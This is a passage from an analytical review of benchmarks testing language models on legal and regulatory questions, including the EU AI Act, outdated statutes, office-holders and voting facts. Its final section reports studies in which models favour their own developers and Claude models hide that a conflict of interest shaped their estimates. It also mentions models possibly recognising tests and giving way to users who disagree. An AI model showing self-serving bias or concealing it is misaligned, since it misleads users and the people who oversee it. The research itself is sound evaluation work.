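| Question and model | From memory | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
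|---|---|---|---|
| New rule applies, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| New rule applies, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| Old rule applies, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Old rule applies, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so 40% or 50% is no better than guessing. ChatGPT-5.1 never got full marks for its reasoning when it answered from memory. Web search was unreliable. Models using it did clearly better on questions set after October 2014 than on older ones, probably because search engines favor recent pages. Web search may therefore make the answers worse for someone whose dispute goes back many years.

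In France, Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models 209 tax questions, such as what a certain threshold was in a given year. The models got 3.0% right from memory, 2.7% when given the current text of the right article, and 98.3% with a search that picks the version by date. The two low figures don't measure accuracy on ordinary tax questions, because the researchers dropped every question that any model answered correctly in four tries from memory, and nearly all the remaining questions have answers that no longer appear in the current text.

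The 98.3% is more informative, but the questions suited the method because each gives the date and 84% name the article. Someone who asks about an old tax bill may give neither, and the model would then have to work out the date from the facts, the step where the models failed in the Chinese test.

Filtering by date also requires a record of past versions of the law. France publishes every version of its tax articles through an official service, which Cymbler and colleagues used. Germany has no official machine-readable collection of past versions, so Prior and colleagues had to rely on a privately run website.

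## The EU AI Act: tests of answers about the law that regulates the models

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems mainly according to what people use them for. Most of its duties fall on *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their own brand, and *deployers*, who use one in their work. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The second covers *high-risk* systems, which include safety components of products listed in the Act's Annex I, such as lifts and toys, and uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications and scoring borrowers. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. At the third level, the main duty is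 to inform people, for example that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Systems at the lowest level, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties.

The Act also covers companies that build *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task and are often built into other products. These companies must follow rules on transparency and copyright, and if a model may pose systemic risks, its provider must assess and reduce them. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models and can demand documents, run evaluations and impose fines. National authorities supervise most AI systems. A chatbot answering a question about the Act may therefore be describing its own developer's duties.

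### A contest with 110 questions

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, November 2026) reported on a contest in which eight AI systems answered 110 open-ended questions about the Act. The German company regenold funded and organized the contest. One of the researchers wrote the questions, some from drafts by a small OpenAI model, and another reviewed them.

Each question comes with up to five criteria that an answer either passes or fails. One easy question is how the Act defines "risk", and its only criterion is that the answer mentions the probability and severity of harm. A harder one is when a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk. The answer has to name high-impact capabilities, the presumption that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission's power to designate a model. It also has to make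 clear that one of the conditions is enough.

The *loose* score is the share of all criteria that a system's answers met. The *strict* score is the share of questions on which the answer met every criterion. An answer that meets three of its four criteria counts as three passes and one failure in the loose score, but as one failure in the strict score.

The published averages imply 288 criteria in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with retrieval met 95.4% of them and met all the criteria on 89.4% of the questions, so it missed about 13 criteria on about 12 questions. Most of its failed answers missed only one criterion. The weakest entrant missed about 82 criteria on 41 questions, an average of two per failed question.

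Under the strict score, systems are more likely to fail questions with many criteria. They failed 31% of the questions that the author had rated hard and 17% of the easy ones, but the hard questions had 3.7 criteria on average and the easy ones 1.8. The systems missed about 13% of the criteria in both groups.

Regenold invited about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five took part without seeing the questions in advance. After seeing their results, they could ask to stay anonymous, and the two that did had the lowest overall scores. The researchers added three baselines: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval system that gave it five excerpts from the official text, and an unnamed search product from early 2025.

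| System | Loose score | Strict score | Strict score after a challenge | Expected references found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 95.1% | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval (baseline) | 95.4% | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 95.4% | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search (baseline) | 94.4% | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 89.7% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
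| Anonymous company | 88.7% | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Unnamed search product (baseline) | 83.8% | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 71.5% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

Virgolin and colleagues conclude that only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all the baselines. That is true of the study's overall score, a geometric mean of eight measures that include brevity, the number of surplus references, tone and speed as well as correctness and references. Calculated from the published measures, the overall score is about 92 for Pharos Labs and 84 for GPT-5.5 with retrieval. Nearly all of that gap comes from Pharos Labs' shorter answers and fewer surplus references.

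The specialist assistants had no clear lead in correctness. Under strict scoring, Ansvar AI got one more question right than GPT-5.5 with retrieval, and Pharos Labs scored slightly lower. With 110 questions, chance could move a score near 90% by about 6 points either way. Compared with GPT-5.5 given five excerpts, the two best assistants give briefer answers and somewhat more precise references, but probably not more correct answers. The other three assistants were less often correct than GPT-5.5.

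The researchers scored references separately, because a user needs the right provision to check an answer. The last column of the table counts a reference as found only if it gives both the right article and the right paragraph. The unnamed search product cited 83% of the expected articles and annexes, but only 54% when the paragraph also had to match. Across all the answers, correct content and correct references were only weakly correlated (0.18), so a correct reference is weak evidence that the rest of the answer is correct.

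Tone doesn't show whether an answer is correct either. The judge found 97% of the university lab's answers professional and clear, but that system got only 63% of the questions fully right.

### Telling the system that it may be wrong

In the contest's "hard mode", each system first received a scripted conversation about the Act and then the question. After it answered, a message told it that the answer was probably incorrect and might contain hallucinations, asked it to think again, and repeated the question. Only the new answer counted.

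The researchers expected this to lower scores, because models tend to give in to users who disagree with them. Six of the eight strict scores fell, but mostly by little. GPT-5.5 with web search fell the most, by 4.3 points, or about five questions. The unnamed search product gained 5.8 points and the anonymous company 4.6. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that the challenge gave systems with poor first answers a useful second try, which fits the pattern.

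The hard mode is a mild test of whether a system keeps its answer when challenged, because the message does not propose a different answer. A real user is more likely to object with something specific, such as "our lawyer says chatbots are exempt", and in the tests with false premises about court cases, some models readily accepted such claims. The published scores are net results, so a system that corrected five answers and spoiled five others would show no change. The hard mode also adds a long conversation and a challenge at the same time, so the scores can't separate their effects.

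### How well the judge judged

GPT-5.4 graded every answer three times, and the three rounds differed by less than one percentage point overall. After the contest, a human reviewer checked 50 of its judgments. About half came from the more doubtful cases, in which GPT-5.4 had marked a criterion as failed or graded it differently between rounds. The reviewer agreed with all 50. In two cases GPT-5.4 had passed the criterion twice and failed it once, and if the sample had included the failing round in both cases, agreement would have been 96%.

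This is good evidence that the judge applied the criteria as written, though only 35 of the 50 judgments concerned correctness. With no disagreement in 35 cases, the true rate of disagreement in cases like these could be as high as about 8%. The judge also comes from the same company as two of the baselines. Virgolin and colleagues mention that models may favor answers from models made by the same company, but they did not test for this.

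The check could not show whether the criteria were right, because the judge was instructed never to question them. An answer that meets every criterion but also invents a fine or a deadline still counts as fully correct, so the 89% is the share of answers that contained everything the author wanted. The share without any false statement may be lower.

### Failed questions

Systems most often failed the question of whether an AI system that structures information or removes duplicates, for a use listed in Annex III, is high-risk. The judge rejected 45 of 48 answers (eight systems, two modes and three rounds of grading). Under the criterion, an answer must be a clear "no" to pass, and "not necessarily", which is how Pharos Labs' answer began, is explicitly a fail.

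"Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. Under the Act, a system in a listed field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. A tool that only removes duplicate job applications is therefore not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it also builds profiles of the applicants. The researchers included the profiling rule in the hard mode's scripted conversation, so each system tested had been given the rule when the judge failed it for not answering with a plain "no".

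A similar question, about systems that detect patterns in past decisions, had 43 failures out of 48. Virgolin and colleagues assumed that a user expects an unambiguous answer, and they concede that these two criteria may partly reflect the author's preference. Removing both criteria could raise nearly every system's strict score by up to 1.8 points.

In other cases, it was fair to demand a clear answer. One user asked about a powerful language model that estimates whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived by email. In the hard mode, GPT-5.5 with retrieval answered that this would not normally be high-risk unless it fell within a high-risk category. The question included enough facts to answer "no", and the condition added no information.

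Another frequently failed question asks for all the risk categories in the Act. The judge rejected 33 of 48 answers, because an answer that used the label "limited risk" had to explain that the Act doesn't define it. Using the label is reasonable, since it is common in explanations of the Act. The Commission's overview still refers to four levels of risk that the Act "defines", although it now calls the third "transparency risk".

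In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 339 scenarios, each meant to be prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. A retrieval system then sorted them, and the intended category counted as the correct answer. The system's F1 score was 0.87 for prohibited scenarios, 0.85 for high-risk, 0.65 for limited-risk and 0.45 for minimal-risk. It recognized only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios.

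Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not clearly define the two lower levels. They based the limited-risk class on Article 50, which sets transparency duties, and on Article 10. But Article 10 sets data requirements only for high-risk systems, so it does not belong in the definition of the limited-risk class. The low scores for the lower levels may be due as much to the labels as to the system. An answer such as "this chatbot is limited-risk" could pass this test and fail regenold's.

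The reference answers for citations can also be disputed. One question asks what duties the Act sets for AI systems that interact directly with people. None of the 16 answers cited both expected references, Articles 50.1 and 50.4. Pharos Labs cited only 50.1, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Article 50.4 covers labeling deepfakes and certain published texts. A deepfake video does not interact with people, so a lawyer could reasonably leave 50.4 out. A reference is worth rechecking when every system misses it, including systems that otherwise find over 90% of the expected references.

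Other failures were real omissions. In one question, a contractor that runs a region's gas supply licenses an AI system, adapts it to local data and puts it into service under its own brand. Rebranding the system makes the contractor a provider, with the duties in Article 16, and using it makes the contractor a deployer, with the duties in Article 26. The judge failed 39 of 48 answers for not covering both.

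Another user asks what a provider must do on learning that its high-risk system poses a risk. The provider must take corrective action immediately and investigate the causes. Pharos Labs' answer made corrective action depend on whether the system broke the rules, which could lead a provider to delay a required action.

### A law that changed during the test

Virgolin and colleagues wrote their reference answers for the law as it stood on May 1, 2026. Six days later, EU negotiators agreed on amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The amendments, published as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect on July 27. They postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The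 table shows how some correct answers changed.

| Subject | Law on May 1, 2026 | Law since July 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Start of duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Number of banned practices | 8 | 9, the last one from December 2, 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support its development |
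| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems | Article 4a, also for deployers and for other AI systems |

The new ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Eight was the correct number of banned practices in the spring, but a model that still gives that number is now wrong.

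The amendments also affect several of the questions that systems often failed. One is about the conditions under which Article 10(5) allows a provider to process sensitive data. The judge failed 36 of 48 answers because they left out data protection law. Article 10(5) has not existed since July 27, and the conditions are now in Article 4a. A good answer today would begin by correcting the user's reference to Article 10(5).

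Another question asks whether the Act fully applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market before August 2, 2026. The Act generally exempts such systems unless their design changes significantly later. The Omnibus moved the cut-off to the new start dates. A hiring system first sold in March 2027 would have been fully covered under the old text but is now exempt until a significant redesign. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, however, its provider and deployer have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

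A third is about an industrial robot with an AI module that slows it down near workers. Under the old text, the robot's ordinary safety assessment also had to cover the Act's high-risk requirements, and the expected references include Article 43.3, which contains that rule. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I that is exempt from most of the Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. The robot's maker probably still needs no separate assessment under the AI Act, but no longer because of Article 43.3.

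Regenold tested the contestants until about mid-August, more than two weeks after the amendments took effect. The instructions for the baseline systems did not mention May 1. A system with web search could therefore have found the new text, given the correct answer for August, and lost points for it. Virgolin and colleagues do not report whether this happened. GPT-5.5 with retrieval avoided this risk because it received excerpts only from the original Act. That helped it in this test but would make it unreliable for a company asking about deadlines now.

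The web also contains drafts that never became law. Parliament adopted one set of amendments on March 26, 2026, and replaced it with the final version on June 16 (European Parliament, 2026). An April article that accurately describes the March version may now cause a search tool to give a wrong answer about the law.

Downloadable document collections also go out of date. The first release of *EU AI Act — structural RAG corpus* (2026), a database that developers can use to build a chatbot, is dated July 16, eight days before the amendments appeared. It divides the Act into paragraphs, presumably including the deleted Article 10(5). RTR's *AI Act Chatbot*, a public service of the Austrian broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, also answers from retrieved documents. The regulator presents its answers as first help without legal effect. Any such chatbot gives the current dates only if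 someone replaces its documents when the law changes. As in the Thai tests, using the wrong version does harm when the rule itself has changed, as these deadlines have.

The benchmark is still useful for measuring how well a system reads a long, complicated regulation. Its authors describe it that way and say it needs regular updates. To reuse it now, a tester could tell each system to answer according to the law as it stood on May 1, 2026, which would also test whether the system can apply the law as of a given date. Revising the criteria would take more work, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) would help because it marks every addition in green and every deletion in red.

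### Multiple-choice exams

Models had done very well on professional exams in AI governance a year earlier. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, gave ten models four sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which certifies specialists. Three of the exams cover privacy, and the fourth covers AI governance, including the EU AI Act. The models answered without access to documents or search.

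On the 99 governance questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.9%, GPT-5-mini 92.9% and GPT-5 91.9%. The weakest model, the small Llama 3 8B, scored 72.7%. The association keeps its scoring formula secret, but the researchers treated about 83% as a certain pass, and nine of the ten models exceeded it. The conclusion that the best three models scored above 90% on all four exams is slightly exaggerated, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7% on US privacy law.

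These scores are a little higher than the strict scores in regenold's contest, but the exams are an easier kind of test because the right answer is always on the page and a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the questions right on average by guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, Llama 3 8B's score of 72.7% would mean that it knew about 64% of the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 93.9% would mean that it knew about 92%.

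The larger problem is that Witherspoon and colleagues did not score the explanations, which are what users read. They asked each model to justify its choice in under 150 words with reference to relevant laws, but scored only the letter. A model could choose correctly, cite an article that does not exist, and still receive full marks. The instructions also ask for the best answer in every case, so models cannot abstain. The governance exam covers ethics, bias testing and organizational roles as well as law, so 93.9% is not a score on the AI Act alone. Its instructions wrongly list the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as an example of a US privacy law. The models still scored well, but a multiple-choice exam cannot show whether any of them noticed the mistake.

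Open-ended questions graded against criteria test whether a model can produce the rule without seeing it among the options, but the score depends on one author's view of what a complete answer contains, as in the "not necessarily" cases. A checklist that two people have written and reviewed is more likely to contain a mistake or a personal preference than a fixed exam key that many candidates have tested.

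Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, asked five models 42 questions about the AI Act and two sets of guidance on AI risk. In one condition the models answered from memory. In the others they received relevant passages and a *knowledge graph*, which maps the rules, risks and actors in the documents and the links between them. A judging model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and adding this material raised the average scores by 0.17 to 0.55 points.

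The largest gains came on questions that required exact quotations from the documents. The researchers conclude that models can't reliably produce these from memory. GPT-5-mini already averaged 4.38 without any documents, so its answers covered the general content quite well. The models received the graph and the original passages together, so the experiment does not show that the graph caused the gains. The results do suggest why a model can pass an exam on AI governance without documents and still misquote the Act.

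### Describing the Act and judging compliance

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge compliance with the Act, for example by deciding whether a particular company's records are good enough under Article 12. This is a different skill from stating that Article 12 requires a high-risk system to keep records. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, in fields such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles, which cover risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts toward compliance and the rest toward some violation.

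Three people with legal training, from a team of six law students, graduates and lawyers, read each excerpt and scored how likely it was to comply with the article, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Ten models then did the same task. The models received the text of the relevant article, so the test does not show whether a model could state what the Act says, or even that the article exists, without being given the text.

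Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts overall. Its score was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalizes large differences more, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o3-mini was furthest from the experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.62. It was lenient, giving a higher score than the median expert on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on 2%.

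A company that checks its own documents with a lenient model could conclude that it complies when an expert would object. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical reduced its bias toward high scores, but its agreement with the experts got worse on all the other measures.

The experts often disagreed with each other too, with agreement of 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one credit-scoring system, the three scores on risk management were 1, 5 and 5. Two of the six annotators leaned strongly in opposite directions, and without them agreement would have been 0.79. Marino and colleagues kept all the scores to avoid picking experts after seeing the results. The median smooths out such differences, so it is easier to match than any single expert's opinion. Gemini's 0.86 therefore does not show that the model judges compliance better than a lawyer does.

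The documents were also short and artificial. The experts generally found them plausible, but assessors told the researchers that real assessments involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. Marino and colleagues describe the benchmark as a snapshot of September 2025. Their reference for the Act links to the Commission's 2021 proposal instead of the law passed in 2024, as does the one in Witherspoon and colleagues' paper.

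*Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli, 2026) reports similar strengths for a tool that reviews compliance with the Act. The tool did well on core obligations and risk levels, but less well on highly technical content and questions involving several regulations. The experts considered it useful before an audit.

Researchers have no official decisions to use as reference answers for the high-risk duties. These duties do not apply until December 2027, so regulators and courts have not yet ruled on what satisfies them. Until they do, a test of compliance judgments measures agreement with experts, who may turn out to be wrong.

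## Agencies, officials and national AI policies

Many facts about AI regulation, such as which countries have a national AI strategy, how many AI bills a parliament passed last year, or who runs the agency that enforces a law, are found in databases, government websites and news reports rather than in statutes. They can change from one day to the next without any amendment to the law. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, asked four models for national figures on AI, and about seven in ten answers were wrong.

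### National figures from memory

Hung took the reference answers from the Global AI Dataset, a public database that combines figures from sources such as the Stanford AI Index, the World Bank and the research group Epoch AI. The test uses 18 indicators, including a country's AI publications, AI patents, AI bills passed, and whether it has published a national AI strategy. Each of the 2,990 observations is one indicator for one country in one year between 2010 and 2023.

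Hung asked every model about every observation in three ways, for a total of 35,880 questions. Each question was a plain request for the number, a comparison with the regional average, or part of a short description of a policy analysis. The models answered from memory, and the basic prompt asked for a number only "if the information is available to you".

An answer counted as correct if its number was within 10% of the database's figure. 27.4% of the answers were correct and 71.8% were wrong. Nearly all of the remaining 0.8% were vague descriptions or answers about a different country, year or indicator. The models declined to answer less than 0.1% of the time.

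| Model | Wrong numbers, all countries | Correct, Global North | Correct, Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 61.2% | 29.7% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.3% | 25.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.5% | 19.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.1% | 11.0% | 15.9% |

Accuracy also varied by subject, from a high of 42.2% on regulation to a low of 1.8% on the computing power used to train a country's AI models and the size of those models. The regulation group has only two indicators, the number of AI bills passed in 2023 and whether the country had published a strategy, and random guessing would get the second right half the time. On computing power and model size, Llama 4 Maverick got none of its 342 answers right, and Qwen3 got one. The reference answers for these are probably weak too, since Epoch AI often has to estimate the figures when companies don't publish them.

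The 71.8% is weak evidence of how well the models know AI policy, because at most 274 of the 2,990 observations, about 9%, concern bills, strategies or mentions of AI in parliaments. Most of the rest are about publications, citations, patents, skills and businesses. Hung's list also labels the count of parliamentary mentions as the annual figure for 2022 but gives its year as 2023, so it is unclear which year's number a model had to supply.

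### Is a wrong estimate a fabrication?

Hung's term "confident fabrications" is too strong for some of the wrong numbers. If a country produced 15,000 AI publications, an answer of 12,000 is an estimate that is 20% too low, while an answer of 200 has no apparent connection to the truth. Hung's rule counts both as fabrications, and the paper does not report how far off the wrong numbers were. Both are still hallucinations if the model presents them as fact, but an analyst who only wants to rank countries could use the first answer and not the second.

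Asking for a comparison with the regional average produced wrong numbers 67.0% of the time, against 75.9% for the plain request. Hung suggests that analysts could phrase their questions as comparisons, though the answers would still be wrong far too often to rely on.

Three of the four models date from spring 2025 and the fourth, Mistral Large 3, from December 2025. All are open-weight, and none could search. Hung left out the years after 2023 so that training cutoffs would not cause the errors, but newer proprietary models may recall more, as the best of them did in the Thai tests. The lack of refusals may not hold under other prompts, since the tests on court cases showed that how often a model refuses depends partly on the prompt.

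### Why African countries came out ahead

The models were more accurate on the Global South than on the Global North, both on average and individually. Hung had expected them to do worse on poorer countries, which appear less often in training text. On average the models were right on 35.1% of questions about African countries, 30.2% for the Americas, 28.1% for Asia, 24.4% for Europe and 23.5% for Oceania. Whether the developer was Chinese or Western made no clear difference.

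The 10% rule allows the same percentage error for every country, so it does not favor countries with small numbers, although one of Hung's explanations is that it does. In Hung's example, a model's answer of 40 publications counts as correct when the truth is 44, but 12,000 counts as wrong when the truth is 15,000. The first answer is off by 9% and the second by 20%. An answer of 13,600 for the larger country would also have been off by 9% and counted as correct. If anything, the rule is harsher on very small numbers, because when the true count is 4, only an answer of 4 is within 10%.

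Small numbers are easier to guess exactly, which Hung doesn't discuss. Most of the 124 countries in the data on AI bills probably passed none in 2023, so a model that answered "0" for every country would have been right about most of them. It would have done best in regions where few parliaments passed any. This would fit both the lead of the African countries and the relatively high score on regulation.

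It remains a guess, because Hung does not report how many of the true values are zero. The percentage error is also undefined for those values, since it requires dividing by zero. Zeros would have raised the African scores if the scoring program accepted an exact "0", and lowered them if it rejected every answer in such cases. Anyone with the database and the models' answers could settle this by recalculating the regional scores without the zeros.

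Hung's other explanation is that the database has some of the hardest figures, such as training compute, almost only for rich countries. This can explain part of the gap, but the two indicators for compute and model size supply just 114 of the 2,990 observations. In a statistical analysis that adjusted for subject, the odds of a wrong number were still about half as high for Africa as for Europe. However, the subjects are broad, and the analysis could not adjust for differences between indicators within each one. The result is therefore weak evidence that models know more about African AI policy than about European AI policy.

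### Dates, provisions and organizations

In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge of policy documents more directly. Their benchmark, PolicyBench, has about 21,000 questions on Chinese government and US federal policies. The easiest level, at least for someone with the documents, covers facts such as a policy's date, the content of one of its articles, or the organization responsible. The next level covers a policy's aims and the interests behind it, and the last requires the model to apply a policy to a situation.

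The eleven models, from 2024 and 2025, were worst at recalling facts. They answered 42% to 62% of these questions correctly for China and 46% to 59% for the United States, but scored 66% to 80% on applying policies. The paper's conclusion that models perform well on recall contradicts its own results.

Scores of 42% to 62% are also worse than they look, because the factual questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false and guessing alone would get a quarter to a half of them right. The wrong options were hard to rule out because Bao and colleagues generated them by telling other models that the correct answer was wrong and asking for another plausible one.

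Twelve university students without policy training also took the test, sometimes with the documents and sometimes without. The documents made a large difference on the factual questions and very little on the questions about aims and interests. Retrieval would probably help a model most on the factual questions too. The policy documents run only to January 2025, when the US administration changed, so some of the US reference answers probably describe policies that the government has since withdrawn.

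### Who holds the office now

Office-holders change more often than most laws. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news in late May and early June 2025. The test involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages, and journalists rated about 3,000 answers.

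Several wrong answers named people who had recently left office. The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis when a broadcaster asked who the Pope was, after Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. An answer to DW, the German international broadcaster, named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took over. Another answer named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO, a post Mark Rutte had held since October 2024.

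News coverage, such as The Sofia Globe's *Study*, reported that the assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. That figure includes poor sourcing, which was the main reason 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems. EBU (2025) found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of answers. Neither the 45% nor the 20% is an error rate for office-holders, who came up in only some of the questions.

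Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, measured that more precisely with newer models that could search the web. They collected 751 cases of public figures who left an official post between February and June 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. For each case they wrote direct questions, such as whether Anne Hidalgo, who left office in March 2026, is currently mayor of Paris. They also wrote requests that only imply the question. In one, a user planning a summit on the "15-minute city", an idea associated with Hidalgo, asks which leaders of major European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. An answer to this request counted as correct if it did not recommend Hidalgo.

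The table shows the share of correct answers when the models used their own companies' search tools. *Effort* is how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Asked directly, low effort | Only implied, low effort | Asked directly, high effort | Only implied, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 76.5% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.7% | 84.6% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
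| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 60.0% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 70.5% | 34.0% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.1% | 68.7% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

At high effort, four of the six models answered direct questions correctly at least 96% of the time. Every model did worse when the request only implied the question. A request to draft a letter to the head of a regulator doesn't ask directly who holds the post, so a user who asks that first is more likely to get the right name.

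The scores for implied questions are lower than an ordinary user would see, because Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the model, without search, recommended the former office-holder in all three tries.

To see what went wrong, the researchers also ran the models with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In a typical setup, about half of the failures on office-holders came from models that never searched for whether the person still held the post. In the rest, the models searched but found nothing conclusive, or found evidence of the change and recommended the person anyway. Models were even worse at noticing that someone had died. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more inclined to check whether someone still holds a post because office-holders change routinely.

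### Voting information

Wrong facts about public services can do more immediate harm, such as causing a voter to miss a registration deadline. In early 2024, a group of election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to basic questions such as where to vote. PBS reported that they judged more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, GPT-4 did best by a wide margin, while Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral were each inaccurate more than 60% of the time.

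Newer models do better, but unevenly. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models before the US midterm elections of November 2026. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Not all the other answers were false. Across all six models, 16% of answers were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline, and another 12% could have misled voters in a way that affected their ability to vote. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as November 4 instead of November 3. DeepSeek relied most on outdated information.

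A test by the company Forum AI from the same year found a much higher figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI asked about the news and counted any error, while ISD asked about voting and singled out errors that could keep people from voting. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to voters' questions, even though accuracy was improving.

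### Do models favor the companies that made them?

AI companies have an interest in how their own models describe them and the rules the companies must follow. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favor their own developers, using 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 prompts, such as a request for a summary or a question about whether to cancel a subscription. Judging models scored each response from 1 to 5 for how favorable it was to the company in the story.

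Finke and Casper measured how much more favorably a company's models treated stories about that company, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how bad each story was. On their scale, 0 means no favoritism, and 1 means a model is entirely favorable to its maker and entirely unfavorable to everyone else. The models from xAI scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. On the five-point scale, that is a difference of about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. They found no evidence of favoritism in the models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. At each of the four companies whose models showed favoritism, the newest general model tested showed the least or tied for the least, though Finke and Casper note that newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

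The favoritism extended to whether the models believed a story. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models doubted 22% of stories about Anthropic in their responses, compared with 9% of stories about other companies. Many of the stories were newer than the models' training data, which gives a model some reason for doubt, but accounting for training cutoffs barely changed the overall results.

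Two of the 25 prompts are about regulation. One asks whether the story is a reason to regulate the company more, and the other asks how regulators should respond. In one response, DeepSeek V4 Pro argued that OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favorable. They report only combined results for all the prompts, so it is unknown whether favoritism was stronger or weaker on the regulation questions.

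In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. They asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, varying which AI company the user said they planned to invest in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the tests may catch Claude's biases better than those of other models.

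Neither team asked models what the law requires of their developers, and there appears to be no published test that does. The contest on the EU AI Act included questions about companies that build general-purpose models but did not compare answers about different companies. There also appears to be no test of what models say about government AI safety institutes or about companies' safety frameworks, which describe how developers will handle dangerous capabilities. Among the closest work, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compares how models score AI policy proposals, not whether their facts are right. Models could make errors about the institutes just by using old names, since the British and American institutes both changed theirs in 2025.

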